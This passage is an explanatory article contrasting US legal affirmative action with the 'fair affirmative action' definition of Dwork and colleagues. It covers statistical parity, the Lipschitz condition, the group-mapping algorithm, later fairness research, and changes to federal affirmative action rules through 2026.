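# Affirmative action in US law and "fair affirmative action" in machine learning: where they diverge

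## What "affirmative action" means to lawyers and to computer scientists

Affirmative action is the usual American name for measures that open jobs, university places and public contracts to under-represented groups. Some of these measures apply regardless of race or sex, such as advertising vacancies publicly instead of filling them by word of mouth. Others give members of a group an advantage in the decision itself. In 2011 five computer scientists used "fair affirmative action" to mean something much narrower, a mathematical property of a decision procedure. A US employer or university that designed its selection process to have that property would usually be breaking the law.

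*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines fair affirmative action by two requirements. The people who receive any given outcome must have the same demographic make-up as the population they came from, and the procedure must treat similar individuals as similarly as the first requirement allows. The definition does not depend on why the groups differ, who is deciding or what is at stake.

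Lawyers have no definition this short. Anderson (2024), in the Congressional Research Service report *Race-Conscious Admissions and Equal Protection in Higher Education*, calls affirmative action "not a legal term" and says people use it to mean that a decision-maker voluntarily considers race to raise the participation or representation of racial minorities. The term also covers steps that a court or regulation requires of an institution with a record of discrimination. According to the Service's *Federal Affirmative Action Law*, the term even appears in statute, which allows judges in employment cases to order "such affirmative action as may be appropriate".

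The closest thing to an official definition of affirmative action came from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination. Its 1979 guidelines, *Affirmative Action Appropriate Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act*, defined it as action appropriate to overcome the effects of past or present practices and other barriers to equal opportunity at work. Examples included training programs, wider recruiting, redesigning jobs so that less skilled people could enter them, and numerical goals with timetables. The agency rescinded the guidelines in June 2026. An employer following them first identified a barrier and then chose a reasonable step to address it, whereas a designer following Dwork and colleagues starts with the goal of equal rates and doesn't need to establish why the rates differed.

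### The computer scientists' vocabulary

A classifier is any procedure that sorts people into outcomes, such as admission or rejection, or a good or poor loan offer. The classifiers in Dwork and colleagues' paper are randomized. Each person gets a set of probabilities, say a 70 percent chance of seeing the better loan offer, and a random draw determines the outcome. Treating two people similarly then means giving them nearly the same probabilities. The method therefore needs a similarity metric, which assigns each pair of people a number for how alike they are for the decision at hand. Dwork and colleagues imagine that a regulator might impose the metric or a civil rights organization might propose it.

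A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, that the law restricts as a basis for decisions. "Group membership" here means having such a trait.

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, holds when each group receives each outcome at the same rate. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a college, 100 of them from group S and 900 from group T, and the college admits 200. Parity requires 20 admissions from S and 180 from T, whatever the exam results were. Dwork and colleagues allow a small tolerance ε. For every set of outcomes O,

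|Pr(O | S) − Pr(O | T)| ≤ ε.

Parity constrains only acceptance rates, so a procedure can satisfy it in absurd ways. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, give the example of a model that accepts 80 percent of men and gives each woman a random 80 percent chance of acceptance, regardless of anything about her. Because of cases like this, Dwork and colleagues reject parity as a sufficient definition of fairness, and fair affirmative action also requires treating similar individuals similarly. The two requirements conflict when the groups differ a good deal on the similarity metric. For that situation, Dwork and colleagues built an algorithm that keeps parity but gives up some of the similar treatment across groups, which they openly describe as preferential treatment.

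### The lawyers' vocabulary

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees equal protection, which limits how a state may classify people. The Fifth Amendment places the same limits on the federal government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Equal Protection Analysis* (2026), how good a reason the government needs depends on the trait it uses. Courts apply strict scrutiny to classifications by race, which means the government must have a compelling interest and pursue it by narrowly tailored means. The government seldom meets this test. Classifications by sex face a milder test and must be substantially related to an important objective. One state failed that test in 1976 when it defended different beer-buying ages for men and women as a traffic safety measure. Classifications by traits such as income or veteran status need only be reasonably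 related to a legitimate interest.

The algebra of the parity formula is the same whether S and T stand for races, sexes or income brackets. Under this ordering, though, a state agency that lowered a cutoff score for one group would face a different legal test depending on whether the group was defined by race, sex or income.

Equal protection does not directly bind private companies, but Congress has regulated discrimination by them through statutes, chiefly two parts of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

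| Rule | Whom it binds | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal protection | State and federal government, including public universities and public employers | Any classification, with the strictest test for race |
| Title VI | Recipients of federal money, including private universities | Race, color, national origin |
| Title VII | Public and private employers with 15 or more employees | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin |

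According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), courts read Title VI as forbidding the same racial discrimination that equal protection forbids. Harvard, a private university, therefore lost its 2023 admissions case on the same reasoning as the public University of North Carolina. A city hiring firefighters must comply with both equal protection and Title VII, while a private warehouse with 200 workers must comply with Title VII. Other statutes cover housing, age and disability.

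Two kinds of claim recur under these statutes, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Mulligan and colleagues' example is a lender that counts marital status against an applicant, which the law forbids even if marital status correlates with credit scores. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice falls more heavily on one group. Lending by ZIP code can do this where ethnic groups live in different areas. Lending that does so is unlawful unless it meets a legitimate business need that no less harmful practice would reasonably meet.

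The legal status of disparate impact is unsettled in late 2026. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that the Justice Department issued an opinion on it that former EEOC leaders call legally flawed. The EEOC is also close to withdrawing its own disparate impact guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but withdrawing them would not change the statute.

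### The charge that computer scientists misread the term

Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, argue that researchers on fair machine learning adopted terms from US anti-discrimination law without their legal meanings. In their view, a measure of bias is of little use in a lawsuit if no judge would accept it as evidence, and companies have little use for a method of correcting bias if the correction is itself unlawful.

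Xiang and Raji begin with "discrimination", which the technical literature treats as a correlation between a protected attribute and a measure such as outcomes or error rates, removable by the right adjustment. Under the statutes, discrimination depends mainly on motive and causation, and the rules vary by domain. Researchers also tend to describe protected groups as minorities, although the law on race and sex is symmetrical and white men brought many of its landmark cases. Xiang and Raji ask their colleagues whether they would want a majority group to use their fairness definitions in a lawsuit against a minority group.

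Machine learning researchers also use "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact" differently from courts. They often equate disparate treatment with feeding a protected attribute into a model, whereas a court looks for discriminatory intent, which an algorithm cannot have. They equate disparate impact with unequal outcomes, but in court unequal outcomes only open a case, and the defendant may still justify the practice. Even then, a plaintiff who can show a less discriminatory alternative wins, a rule that Xiang and Raji state backwards. The two doctrines can also conflict. New Haven threw out a firefighters' promotion exam to avoid an unequal result and lost a disparate treatment case for doing so.

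Some of Xiang and Raji's complaints concern what the technical definitions leave out. Black women have lost cases because they could not show harm to Black people in general or to women in general, and a metric that checks one attribute at a time can miss the same harm. In the technical literature, "procedural fairness" has narrowed to the choice of input features, with little attention to whether anyone can contest the result. Xiang and Raji also fault the lawyers. In 2019 the federal housing department proposed to shield housing algorithms from disparate impact claims if the algorithms omitted protected attributes and close proxies, although omitting a variable does not rule out a causal link. They add that many of the systems researchers worry about are not covered by the law at all. When Facebook let advertisers exclude users by "ethnic affinity", the legal actions covered only advertisements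 for housing, jobs and credit.

Xiang and Raji quote two papers on affirmative action, Dwork and colleagues' and *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (Kannan, Roth and Ziani, 2018). The second models mathematically how a college's admission and grading rules affect later hiring, and describes affirmative action as admissions decisions that "explicitly take demographics into account". Xiang and Raji call this understanding inaccurate and cite the Supreme Court's admissions cases. When they wrote, the law barred a school seeking racial diversity from using quotas or point systems, but let it weigh race as one factor among many in judging each applicant as an individual. Schools responded by staying vague about how much race counted. A developer who copied them would have to obscure the role of the protected attribute or drop it, and fairness researchers regard both as naive.

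Xiang and Raji's account is now partly out of date. The bar on quotas remains, but in 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Supreme Court effectively ended its approval of race as a factor in admissions. Anderson notes that a university may still consider what applicants write about their own experience of race.

Their argument also conflates what the phrase means with what courts allow. In the 1970s the medical school of the University of California at Davis set aside 16 of its 100 places and considered only minority applicants for them. The school lost in the Supreme Court in 1978, but lawyers still call the program affirmative action, so a ruling against quotas cannot show that quotas fall outside the term. As a point about meaning, the charge against Kannan and colleagues looks weak because they were describing what many US colleges did, in words close to Anderson's.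 "Explicitly" fits poorly with schools that kept the role of race vague, and the definition omits outreach and training, but it is a fair description of race-conscious admissions in 2018. Dwork and colleagues wrote of what "may be called" fair affirmative action and made no claim about legal doctrine.

Of the many practices called affirmative action, Dwork and colleagues formalized a guaranteed proportion, the version courts have rejected most consistently. A developer who assumes the method is lawful because the phrase is familiar will be making a serious mistake.

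### Two purposes behind one body of law

Xiang and Raji also draw a distinction that explains much of lawyers' disagreement over affirmative action. On the anti-classification view, it is wrong to sort people by a protected attribute, whoever benefits. On the anti-subordination view, lasting hierarchy between groups is wrong, and the law should help dismantle it even if that means treating groups differently. Computer scientists know anti-classification well as "fairness through unawareness", which means withholding the attribute from the model. Xiang and Raji find that computer scientists rarely cite anti-subordination to justify their methods, even those that may serve it.

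The EEOC has changed its reading of Title VII. In its 1979 guidelines, the agency said the statute was meant to improve the economic and social conditions of minorities and women by providing equal opportunity at work. Employers could set race-conscious or sex-conscious goals, even if the people who benefited had not been victims of the earlier practices. The agency held that nondiscrimination and voluntary correction depended on each other. When the EEOC (2026) announced that it was rescinding those guidelines, it said they conflicted with the text of Title VII and with Supreme Court decisions giving every individual the same protections. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out that the rescission leaves in place two Supreme Court decisions that allow some voluntary plans in limited circumstances.

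Fair affirmative action does not fit either purpose well. Dwork and colleagues' algorithm treats S and T differently to reach parity, which is classification by group. Yet the definition does not require S to have been subordinated, and the guarantee would work just as well for a privileged minority. Dwork and colleagues do mention one rationale close to anti-subordination, that a similarity metric may miss potential that unequal access to resources left undeveloped. They offer it as one philosophy behind affirmative action, and a user of the algorithm need not show that it applies.

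The legal and computer science notions of affirmative action can be compared by their target, their way of comparing individuals, their use of group membership at any stage of the decision, and their justification. The target is equal rates for Dwork and colleagues, while for a lawyer it may be anything from a wider pool of applicants to a numerical goal. The algorithm compares individuals using a similarity metric, while equal protection law relies on the idea of "similarly situated" people. Courts require anyone who classifies by race to justify doing so, but the mathematical definition requires no justification.

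## How the machine learning method reaches parity

Dwork and colleagues developed their method with online credit advertising in mind. In 2010 the *Wall Street Journal* described a tracking network that sorted visitors to a credit card company's website into 66 market segments. The company used these segments to decide which cards to show each visitor. Dwork and colleagues saw a risk of steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minority groups toward worse credit. They did not want fairness to depend on the good intentions of such a company, which they call the vendor. In their scheme, a trusted party holds the personal data and classifies people, while the vendor only states how much it would lose from each possible result.

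### Treating similar people similarly

Let M(x) be the set of probabilities that a rule M gives person x, and let d(x, y) be the distance between x and y under the similarity metric. In the simplest version, distances run from 0, for two people who are interchangeable for the decision at hand, to 1. The Lipschitz condition limits how differently the rule may treat any pair:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

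D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With only two outcomes, such as a good loan offer and a worse one, D is the difference between two people's chances of the good offer. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70 percent chance, the other's chance must lie between 60 and 80 percent. An ordinary cutoff score breaks this condition whenever two people with nearly the same score fall on opposite sides of it, since one then has a chance of 1 and the other a chance of 0. Random draws let the chance change gradually with the score.

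Dwork and colleagues also give a version of D based on ratios, in which two people's probabilities of any outcome may differ by a factor of at most e^d(x, y). Their condition generalizes differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics that requires the published results to change only slightly when one person's record changes.

The vendor's preferences enter through a loss function L(x, a), the cost to the vendor of giving person x outcome a. The trusted party looks for the rule that minimizes the vendor's average loss,

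average over all x of Σₐ M(x)(a) · L(x, a),

among all rules that satisfy the Lipschitz condition. This is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently, because both the loss and the constraints are linear in the unknown probabilities. For 1,000 people, the condition covers 499,500 pairs. A solution always exists, since giving everybody the same chances satisfies the condition under any metric. The program covers only the people in the data, though, and Dwork and colleagues note that extending the rule to new people is a further problem.

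Vendors with different goals can use the same metric with different loss functions. For example, one advertiser may want customers with good credit and another may want customers with poor credit. But neither can treat two people differently if the distance between them is 0 under the metric, even if doing so would be more profitable.

### Why equal rates are not enough

Dwork and colleagues give several examples of what can go wrong when a decision-maker has to meet statistical parity and nothing else.

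In a self-fulfilling prophecy, a decision-maker chooses unqualified members of a group, through malice or carelessness, and their failures then seem to justify discrimination against the whole group. Dwork and colleagues mention firms audited on how many minority candidates they interview. These firms apparently interview enough minority candidates but take less care to find the strongest ones, who might compete well for the job.

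Parity for a group also does not guarantee parity for its subsets, which makes subset targeting possible. Suppose an advertiser must show an ad to HIV-positive people at the same rate as to everyone else, but mainly wants to reach people with AIDS. It can meet the requirement by showing the ad often to HIV-positive people who have AIDS and seldom to those who do not. In the same way, a company can show an ad to the members of S most likely to want the product and to the members of T least likely to want it. Both groups see the ad at the same rate, but almost everyone who clicks belongs to S.

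*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) points to a newer problem, predictive multiplicity, in which many models with nearly equal overall performance give different predictions for particular individuals. Earlier research found that methods tuned only for accuracy and group-level fairness can make this worse. An applicant's result may depend on which of several equally good models the developer happened to choose.

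The full Lipschitz condition discourages most of these abuses. A lender that gave good offers to the weakest members of S would have to give them to equally weak members of T as well. But the condition does not guarantee parity, and Dwork and colleagues worked out exactly how far from parity it can leave two groups.

### How large a gap the condition allows

An example from Dwork and colleagues, scaled to 1,000 people, has two groups. Group S has 100 members, 90 with low credit scores and 10 with high scores. Group T has 900 members, 90 with low scores and 810 with high scores. The distance is 0 between people in the same score band and 1 between people in different bands. A lender that shows the good offer only to high scorers satisfies the Lipschitz condition, but the offer reaches 10 percent of S and 90 percent of T.

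The earthmover distance measures how different two groups are under a given metric. If each group is a pile of earth with a total weight of 1, distributed as its members are, the earthmover distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the weight moved times the distance it travels. In the example, the low band contains 90 percent of S but only 10 percent of T. Matching T's distribution means moving 80 percent of S a distance of 1, so the earthmover distance is 0.8.

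Dwork and colleagues prove that, for a metric that never exceeds 1, the largest gap in rates a Lipschitz rule can produce equals the earthmover distance between the groups. The lender's rule in the example reaches this maximum, since the gap between 90 percent and 10 percent is 0.8.

Any plan for moving S onto T pairs members of S with members of T. Within each pair, the two people's chances differ by at most the distance between them, so the group averages differ by at most the average distance across pairs. The plan with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit. Dwork and colleagues complete the proof by using linear programming duality to show that some Lipschitz rule always reaches this limit. They need the cap of 1 on the metric because the earthmover distance could otherwise exceed 1, but a gap between two rates cannot.

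A regulator with the metric and the population data can therefore calculate the largest possible gap between the groups before any vendor states its preferences. If the gap is small, the Lipschitz condition already brings the groups close to parity and nobody needs to do anything more. If it is large, parity and similar treatment conflict.

The conflict can be severe, as in the loan example. The Lipschitz condition forces everyone in a score band to have the same chance of the good offer. If that chance is h for high scorers and l for low scorers, S receives the offer at a rate of 0.1h + 0.9l and T at a rate of 0.9h + 0.1l. The two rates are equal only if h = l, so parity requires the lender to ignore credit scores altogether.

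Giving up parity is also risky, because a lender hostile to S could replace the worse offer with an insulting message meant to drive customers away. The lender would lose 90 of the 100 members of S but only 90 of the 900 members of T, while still treating everyone with the same score alike.

### Mapping one group onto the other

For groups this different, Dwork and colleagues relax the Lipschitz condition between members of S and members of T but keep it within each group. They add that this makes particular sense when information about distances between the groups is less reliable than information about distances within them. The procedure has four steps.

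1. Map S onto T. Each member x of S gets a probability μₓ(y) of being matched with each member y of T. Together the matches must spread S evenly over T, up to the tolerance ε, and similar members of S must get similar matches. Among all the mappings that qualify, choose the one with the smallest average distance between people and their matches.
2. Reweight the vendor's loss so that each member of T also stands in for the members of S matched with them: L′(y, a) = L(y, a) + Σₓ μₓ(y) · L(x, a), where the sum runs over S.
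3. Solve the linear program for T alone, using L′.
4. Combine the results. A member of T gets the probabilities from step 3. A member of S gets the average of their matches' probabilities, weighted by μₓ.

In the loan example with ε = 0, the 10 high scorers in S match high scorers in T, so they move a distance of 0. The 90 low scorers in S fill the rest of T's distribution, most of which is in the high band. Because these low scorers are at distance 0 from one another, they must all have the same matching probabilities. Each matches a high scorer in T with probability 8/9 and a low scorer with probability 1/9. The average distance moved across S is 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8.

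Suppose the lender earns g on each good offer to a high scorer and loses c on each good offer to a low scorer. The 810 high scorers in T stand in for 10 high scorers and, on average, 80 low scorers from S. Making the good offer to the high band of T is therefore worth 820g − 80c, which is positive if c is less than 10.25g. The low band of T stands in only for low scorers, so the lender makes no good offers there. If c were larger than 10.25g, the solution would be to make no good offers to anyone, which also satisfies parity.

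| People | Number | Chance of the good offer by score alone | Chance after the mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, high score | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| S, low score | 90 | 0 | 8/9 |
| T, high score | 810 | 1 | 1 |
| T, low score | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| All of S | 100 | 10% | 90% |
| All of T | 900 | 90% | 90% |

Dwork and colleagues prove that the combined rule satisfies parity up to ε and the Lipschitz condition for every pair within S and every pair within T. Between the groups, they prove only a bound on violations of the condition. For each member of S, the largest violation is the most by which the difference in treatment between that person and any member of T exceeds the distance between them. The average of these violations over S is at most the average distance that the mapping moved people in step 1. This is because each member of S inherits the treatment of their matches, which can violate the condition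 only by as much as the matches differ from that person.

In the example, each low scorer in S has a chance of 8/9, while a low scorer in T at distance 0 has none, so the excess is 8/9. For high scorers it is zero. The average is 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8, which equals the bound. Dwork and colleagues describe the Lipschitz condition between groups as holding "on average", with this expected violation. That description is generous when the violation is 0.8 out of a possible 1. The bound is small when the groups are similar, but it gives little protection when they are far apart, which is the situation the procedure was designed for.

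A looser tolerance reduces the average violation by as much as it lets the groups' loan rates differ. With ε = 0.1, the lender could give loans to 80 percent of S and 90 percent of T. A low scorer in S would then have a 7/9 chance of a loan, and the average violation would fall to 0.7.

Dwork and colleagues reject the seemingly simpler method of adding parity to the original linear program and dropping the Lipschitz condition between groups, because it would permit the self-fulfilling prophecy again. In the example, a lender could make the good offer to all 90 low scorers in S and refuse all 10 high scorers. S would reach the required 90 percent, and the Lipschitz condition within S would hold, since the two bands are at distance 1. The mapping prevents this by matching S's high scorers with T's high scorers.

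Dwork and colleagues also allow the trusted party to skip the reweighting in step 2, so the vendor has no influence over how S fares. A vendor that knows little about S might ask for this. They also imagine a vendor with a "(hypothetical) special legal status based on past discrimination against" S.

The loan example is easier than many real cases because a lender can show the good offer to as many people as it likes. Suppose the same 1,000 people apply to a college with 200 places, and the college wants high scorers but must choose among them at random. If it uses scores alone, each of the 820 high scorers has about a 24 percent chance of admission. If it adds the 200-place limit to the program as a constraint and uses the mapping, the chance falls to about 22 percent for high scorers, while it is about 20 percent for low scorers in S and zero for low scorers in T. The 10 high scorers in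 S also lose slightly, even though their group gains.

### Changing the metric instead

Dwork and colleagues also suggest keeping the Lipschitz condition but replacing the metric d with a new metric d′ that stays as close as possible to d while making the earthmover distance between S and T small. By their theorem, any rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition under d′ comes close to parity.

If the original metric doesn't capture undeveloped potential in group S, the strongest members of S are more like the strongest members of group T than like members of T with the same records. Dwork and colleagues would therefore change the distances between members of different groups and keep the distances within each group, except perhaps to rescale them. They compare this with some colleges' practice of adding points to disadvantaged students' SAT scores.

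The mapping and an adjusted metric can lead to similar decisions. Under the mapping, a low scorer in S and a low scorer in T openly get different chances even though the metric counts them as similar. An adjusted metric no longer counts them as similar, so there is no violation to report. But anyone who uses an adjusted metric is asserting that equal scores do not mean equal ability or promise across the two groups, and that could be wrong. Someone who accepts the scores as accurate can still use the mapping because they want equal rates.

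### What the method leaves open

The method above requires someone to supply the metric, and the algorithm works the same way whether that metric is right or wrong. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Ideally, it would accurately reflect who is similar, but they expect that in practice it will be society's best approximation, published and open to revision.

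Dwork and colleagues sketch some ways to build a metric. Machine learning might supply distances within each of the groups S and T, while comparisons between the groups may need human judgment. One could build a metric for T and then place each member of S at the position of a comparable member of T. Another option is to ask a panel of experts about selected pairs and fill in the remaining distances, though they leave open how many questions that would take.

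*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) makes progress on the last of these ideas. It presents an algorithm that learns a metric from people's answers to comparisons among three individuals, such as which of two patients is more like a third. Bradley-Terry models are statistical models that turn the results of pairwise contests into rankings. The paper proves that the algorithm recovers the metric underlying the answers. This helps a developer who already knows whose answers to trust, but a panel with a shared prejudice would produce a metric with the same prejudice.

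An admissions system at St. George Hospital Medical School shows how this can happen with past decisions. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, recount that its designers trained it on records of manual screening, in which staff had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes. Non-native speakers made more of these mistakes, so the system learned to associate race, birthplace and address with rejection. The association persisted after non-native speakers' English had improved. A similarity metric learned from the same records could have rated well-qualified applicants as very dissimilar because of where they were born.

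Dwork and colleagues also leave overlapping protected groups for future work. The procedure maps one group onto one other group, and a mapping that equalizes rates by race need not equalize them by sex, so an employer who wants parity by both may not get it. Splitting the population into separate combinations, such as Black women and white men, would remove the overlap, and Dwork and colleagues expect groups without overlap to be easier to handle. But the number of combinations grows quickly with each added attribute, and some will contain very few people.

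The paper also gives no test for when parity is desirable. Its section on fair affirmative action considers what to do "if we want to ensure statistical parity." Makhlouf and colleagues argue that the right notion of fairness depends on the situation, including whether a reliable record of the correct outcome exists, whether the groups differ in how often that outcome occurs, how serious the different kinds of mistake are, and whether there is a regulation to enforce. In the loan example, the case for parity is weak if credit scores predict repayment equally well in both groups and the lender's only aim is to avoid defaults. It is much stronger if the scores are poor evidence about S, or if the lender wants to widen access to credit.

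### Recent attempts to combine parity with similar treatment

Researchers now usually call parity and related conditions "group fairness" and similar treatment of similar people "individual fairness". *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reviews work that addresses both and gives a short argument for why they conflict. Suppose a model's scores differ between groups, and a developer adjusts them as little as possible to reach parity. The adjustment has to depend on group membership, so at least some people with the same original score end up with different results.

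Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, turn this argument into theorems. They exclude useless solutions that satisfy both conditions, such as giving everyone the same prediction, and study the most accurate way of reaching parity. Unless the predictions already satisfy parity, this solution breaks the Lipschitz condition between groups. Multiplying every distance by a constant, however large, does not help, because people with the same record are at distance 0 and must still receive the same prediction. Moving only partway to parity still breaks the condition, and so does adding random noise that averages to zero, if one compares people's expected results. The theorems assume that the adjustment covers every possible score in every group.

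A weaker version of individual fairness requires only that people who start within some distance ε of each other end within a larger distance δ, so people with the same record may receive somewhat different results. (This ε is unrelated to the tolerance for parity.) Xu and Strohmer show that the most accurate parity solution meets this requirement if it changes nobody's prediction by more than (δ − ε)/2. Suppose a college predicts grades and sets ε at 0.1 grade points and δ at 0.5. If two students' predicted grades start within 0.1 of each other and each changes by at most 0.2, they will end within 0.5 of each other. If parity would require larger changes, the college can adjust the predictions part of the way toward parity and stop at that limit.

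Xu and Strohmer also describe the most accurate solution. With equal numbers of men and women, it averages the predictions for a man and a woman at the same percentile of their own groups. If the man's predicted grade is 3.0 and the woman's is 3.4, both get 3.2. They call this "relative similarity", since it compares people by their position within their own group, whereas the usual Lipschitz condition compares them by their position in the whole population. It is close to the view behind Dwork and colleagues' adjusted metric, which treats the strongest members of S as similar to the strongest members of T.

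Dwork and colleagues argue that optimizing for accuracy also prevents the self-fulfilling prophecy, because careless choices within a group make the predictions worse. That seems right for an institution that wants accurate predictions. It does not help with a hostile vendor, whose loss function may reward bad choices. Such vendors are the reason Dwork and colleagues have someone else hold the data.

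In *Fairness Through Matching*, Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove that every model that satisfies exact parity implicitly matches people across groups. If the groups are the same size, one can find the matching by ranking each group by predicted score and pairing people of equal rank. Two models can satisfy parity equally well even if one pairs people with similar records and the other pairs people who have almost nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore first choose a matching with a low average distance between matched people, then train the model to give them similar scores.

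Matching also limits subset targeting. Kim and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between groups within any subset of the population. The bound shrinks as the distance between matched people falls, but it also depends on how much the groups differ within the subset, which the developer cannot control. They tested the method on Dutch census data with sex as the protected attribute, comparing models that all had an overall gap in average scores of 0.120. Among married people, the gap was 0.152 with matching and between 0.164 and 0.187 with three standard methods. Among unmarried people, it was 0.036 with matching and between 0.045 and 0.098 with the others. Matching produced smaller gaps in both subsets, but the gap among married people was still larger than the overall gap.

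Kim and colleagues also measured how often a model's decision stayed the same when they changed only a person's group membership. On three of four datasets, matching kept more decisions the same than all three standard methods did. On the Dutch data, 98.0 percent stayed the same, compared with 95.2 percent for the best alternative. On the fourth, which concerns bank marketing, one standard method did slightly better, with 97.8 percent against 97.2. The test is narrower than the Lipschitz condition because it covers only pairs of people who are identical apart from group membership, but those are the pairs for which Dwork and colleagues' procedure relaxes that condition the most. Like Dwork and colleagues, Kim and colleagues handle only two groups.

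Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, consider applicants who know the rule and can improve their records with effort. With a fixed cutoff, an applicant just close enough to reach it makes the effort and gets in, while someone slightly further away has no reason to try. They prove that, under mild conditions, any fixed cutoff therefore treats some similar people very differently, both in their results and in the effort they make. Drawing the cutoff at random solves the problem if no narrow range of cutoffs is too likely, and a linear program finds the most accurate way to do this. To add parity, they use a separate distribution of cutoffs for each group, so applicants from different groups can face different odds with the same record.

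Dwork and colleagues also gave up similar treatment across groups in 2011, keeping it only within each group. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) still presents this approach as the way to combine individual fairness with parity when groups differ greatly.

Most of the methods that Benítez-Peña and colleagues reviewed offer less assurance of parity than Dwork and colleagues' procedure, which guarantees it up to a stated tolerance. A common approach adds two penalties to the model's training objective, one for gaps between groups and one for treating similar people differently, and lets the developer choose the weight of each. This is flexible, but the penalties only discourage violations. Most of the testing relies on the same three datasets, which cover income, criminal reoffending and credit. Most methods also assume that the developer knows every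 person's group membership during training, which Benítez-Peña and colleagues say is rarely true in practice or in regulated settings. They found little guidance on how to choose the weights or fit them to legal constraints.

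## How US law permits and limits affirmative action

The legal rules for a US institution that wants to use one of these methods depend on whether it is an employer, a university or a government, why it considers race or sex, and how directly they affect its decisions. These rules come from presidential orders, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and half a century of Supreme Court cases, and several have changed since 2023.

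### Four forms of affirmative action

Outreach and recruitment widen the pool of applicants without changing how they are selected. An employer that advertises at historically Black colleges still judges every applicant by the same standard. Few people object to this, but events open to only one group are more contentious. The EEOC has sued a Coca-Cola bottler for excluding men from a 2024 women's forum that included speakers, team-building exercises and paid accommodation. The company replied that the forum only widened the pool of candidates for promotion and did not affect the choice among them, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's newsletter, *DEI Task Force Update (May 6, 2026)*.

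In a self-audit with goals, an employer compares its workforce with the people available for the work, sets a numerical goal where a group is under-represented, and looks for the cause. Minnesota requires this of its state agencies, and the Justice Department's *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit against the state describes the system. Each agency estimates what percentage of the qualified people in its labor market are women, members of listed racial minorities or people with disabilities. State training material calls this estimate "What We Should Look Like." If a group's share of a job category is below the estimate, the agency sets a goal and a timetable. A manager who wants to hire someone from outside the under-represented groups must justify the choice in writing. These justifications can reveal an unnecessary job requirement or a poor recruiting method, which the agency can change.

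Minnesota's Department of Human Services goes further by requiring an equal opportunity office to approve the justification before a manager can make such an offer. Managers must also interview at least three under-represented candidates if the pool has that many. Although a goal doesn't determine whom a manager hires, rules like these make some hires harder to make than others, which the Justice Department regards as discrimination.

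A preference in selection makes group membership a factor in deciding whom to select. For example, a school might reserve places for a group, add points to its members' scores or treat race as one consideration among many. Fair affirmative action is also a preference in selection when the groups differ on the similarity metric.

Courts can also order affirmative action after they find discrimination. In 1972 a federal judge found that Alabama's state police had not had a Black trooper in 37 years. After a decade of delay, the court ordered that half of the troopers promoted to corporal be Black, as long as qualified Black candidates were available. The requirement would last until a quarter of the corporals were Black or the force had a fair promotion procedure. The Supreme Court upheld the order 5–4 in *United States v. Paradise* (1987).

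### The rules for federal contractors

President Kennedy's Executive Order 10925 (1961) required government contractors to take "affirmative action" to ensure that they hired and treated people "without regard to their race, creed, color, or national origin." The phrase meant an active effort to achieve race-blind treatment, and the order contained nothing about proportions.

President Lyndon Johnson's Executive Order 11246 (1965) kept this language and put the Labor Department in charge of enforcement. A 1967 amendment added sex to the protected categories. The department's regulations required contractors with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more to write a yearly plan comparing their workforce with the people available for each group of jobs, and to set goals where women or minorities were underrepresented. Under the regulations, a goal was not a quota and did not justify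 preferring anyone. A contractor could therefore break the rules by ignoring a shortfall or by choosing people because of their race to correct it.

President Trump revoked the 1965 order on January 21, 2025, with Executive Order 14173. Three days later the Secretary of Labor told the department's contract compliance office to stop all investigation and enforcement under the old order, according to Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update (August 1, 2025)* (2025).

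The new order requires contractors to certify that they run no diversity programs that violate anti-discrimination law. A contractor that certifies this falsely can be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from anyone who defrauds it. In May 2025 the Justice Department launched a Civil Rights Fraud Initiative to bring such claims, and IBM was the first company to settle. Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update (April 13, 2026)* reports that IBM was accused of, among other things, limiting some educational opportunities by race or sex, which it denies.

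Federal contractors still have affirmative action duties toward people with disabilities and certain veterans. Congress wrote these duties into Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act and the Vietnam Era Veterans' Readjustment Assistance Act, so a president cannot revoke them by executive order. The Labor Department suspended enforcement in January 2025 and resumed it that July. It also proposed loosening the disability rules, including the current goal that people with disabilities make up 7 percent of each job group.

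State requirements also remain in force. *Will DOJ Affirmative Action Case Reach Supreme Court* (2026), from SHRM, a professional association for human resources managers, notes that Washington, like Minnesota, requires its state agencies to have affirmative action plans, and that several states have requirements for their own contractors.

### Voluntary plans under Title VII

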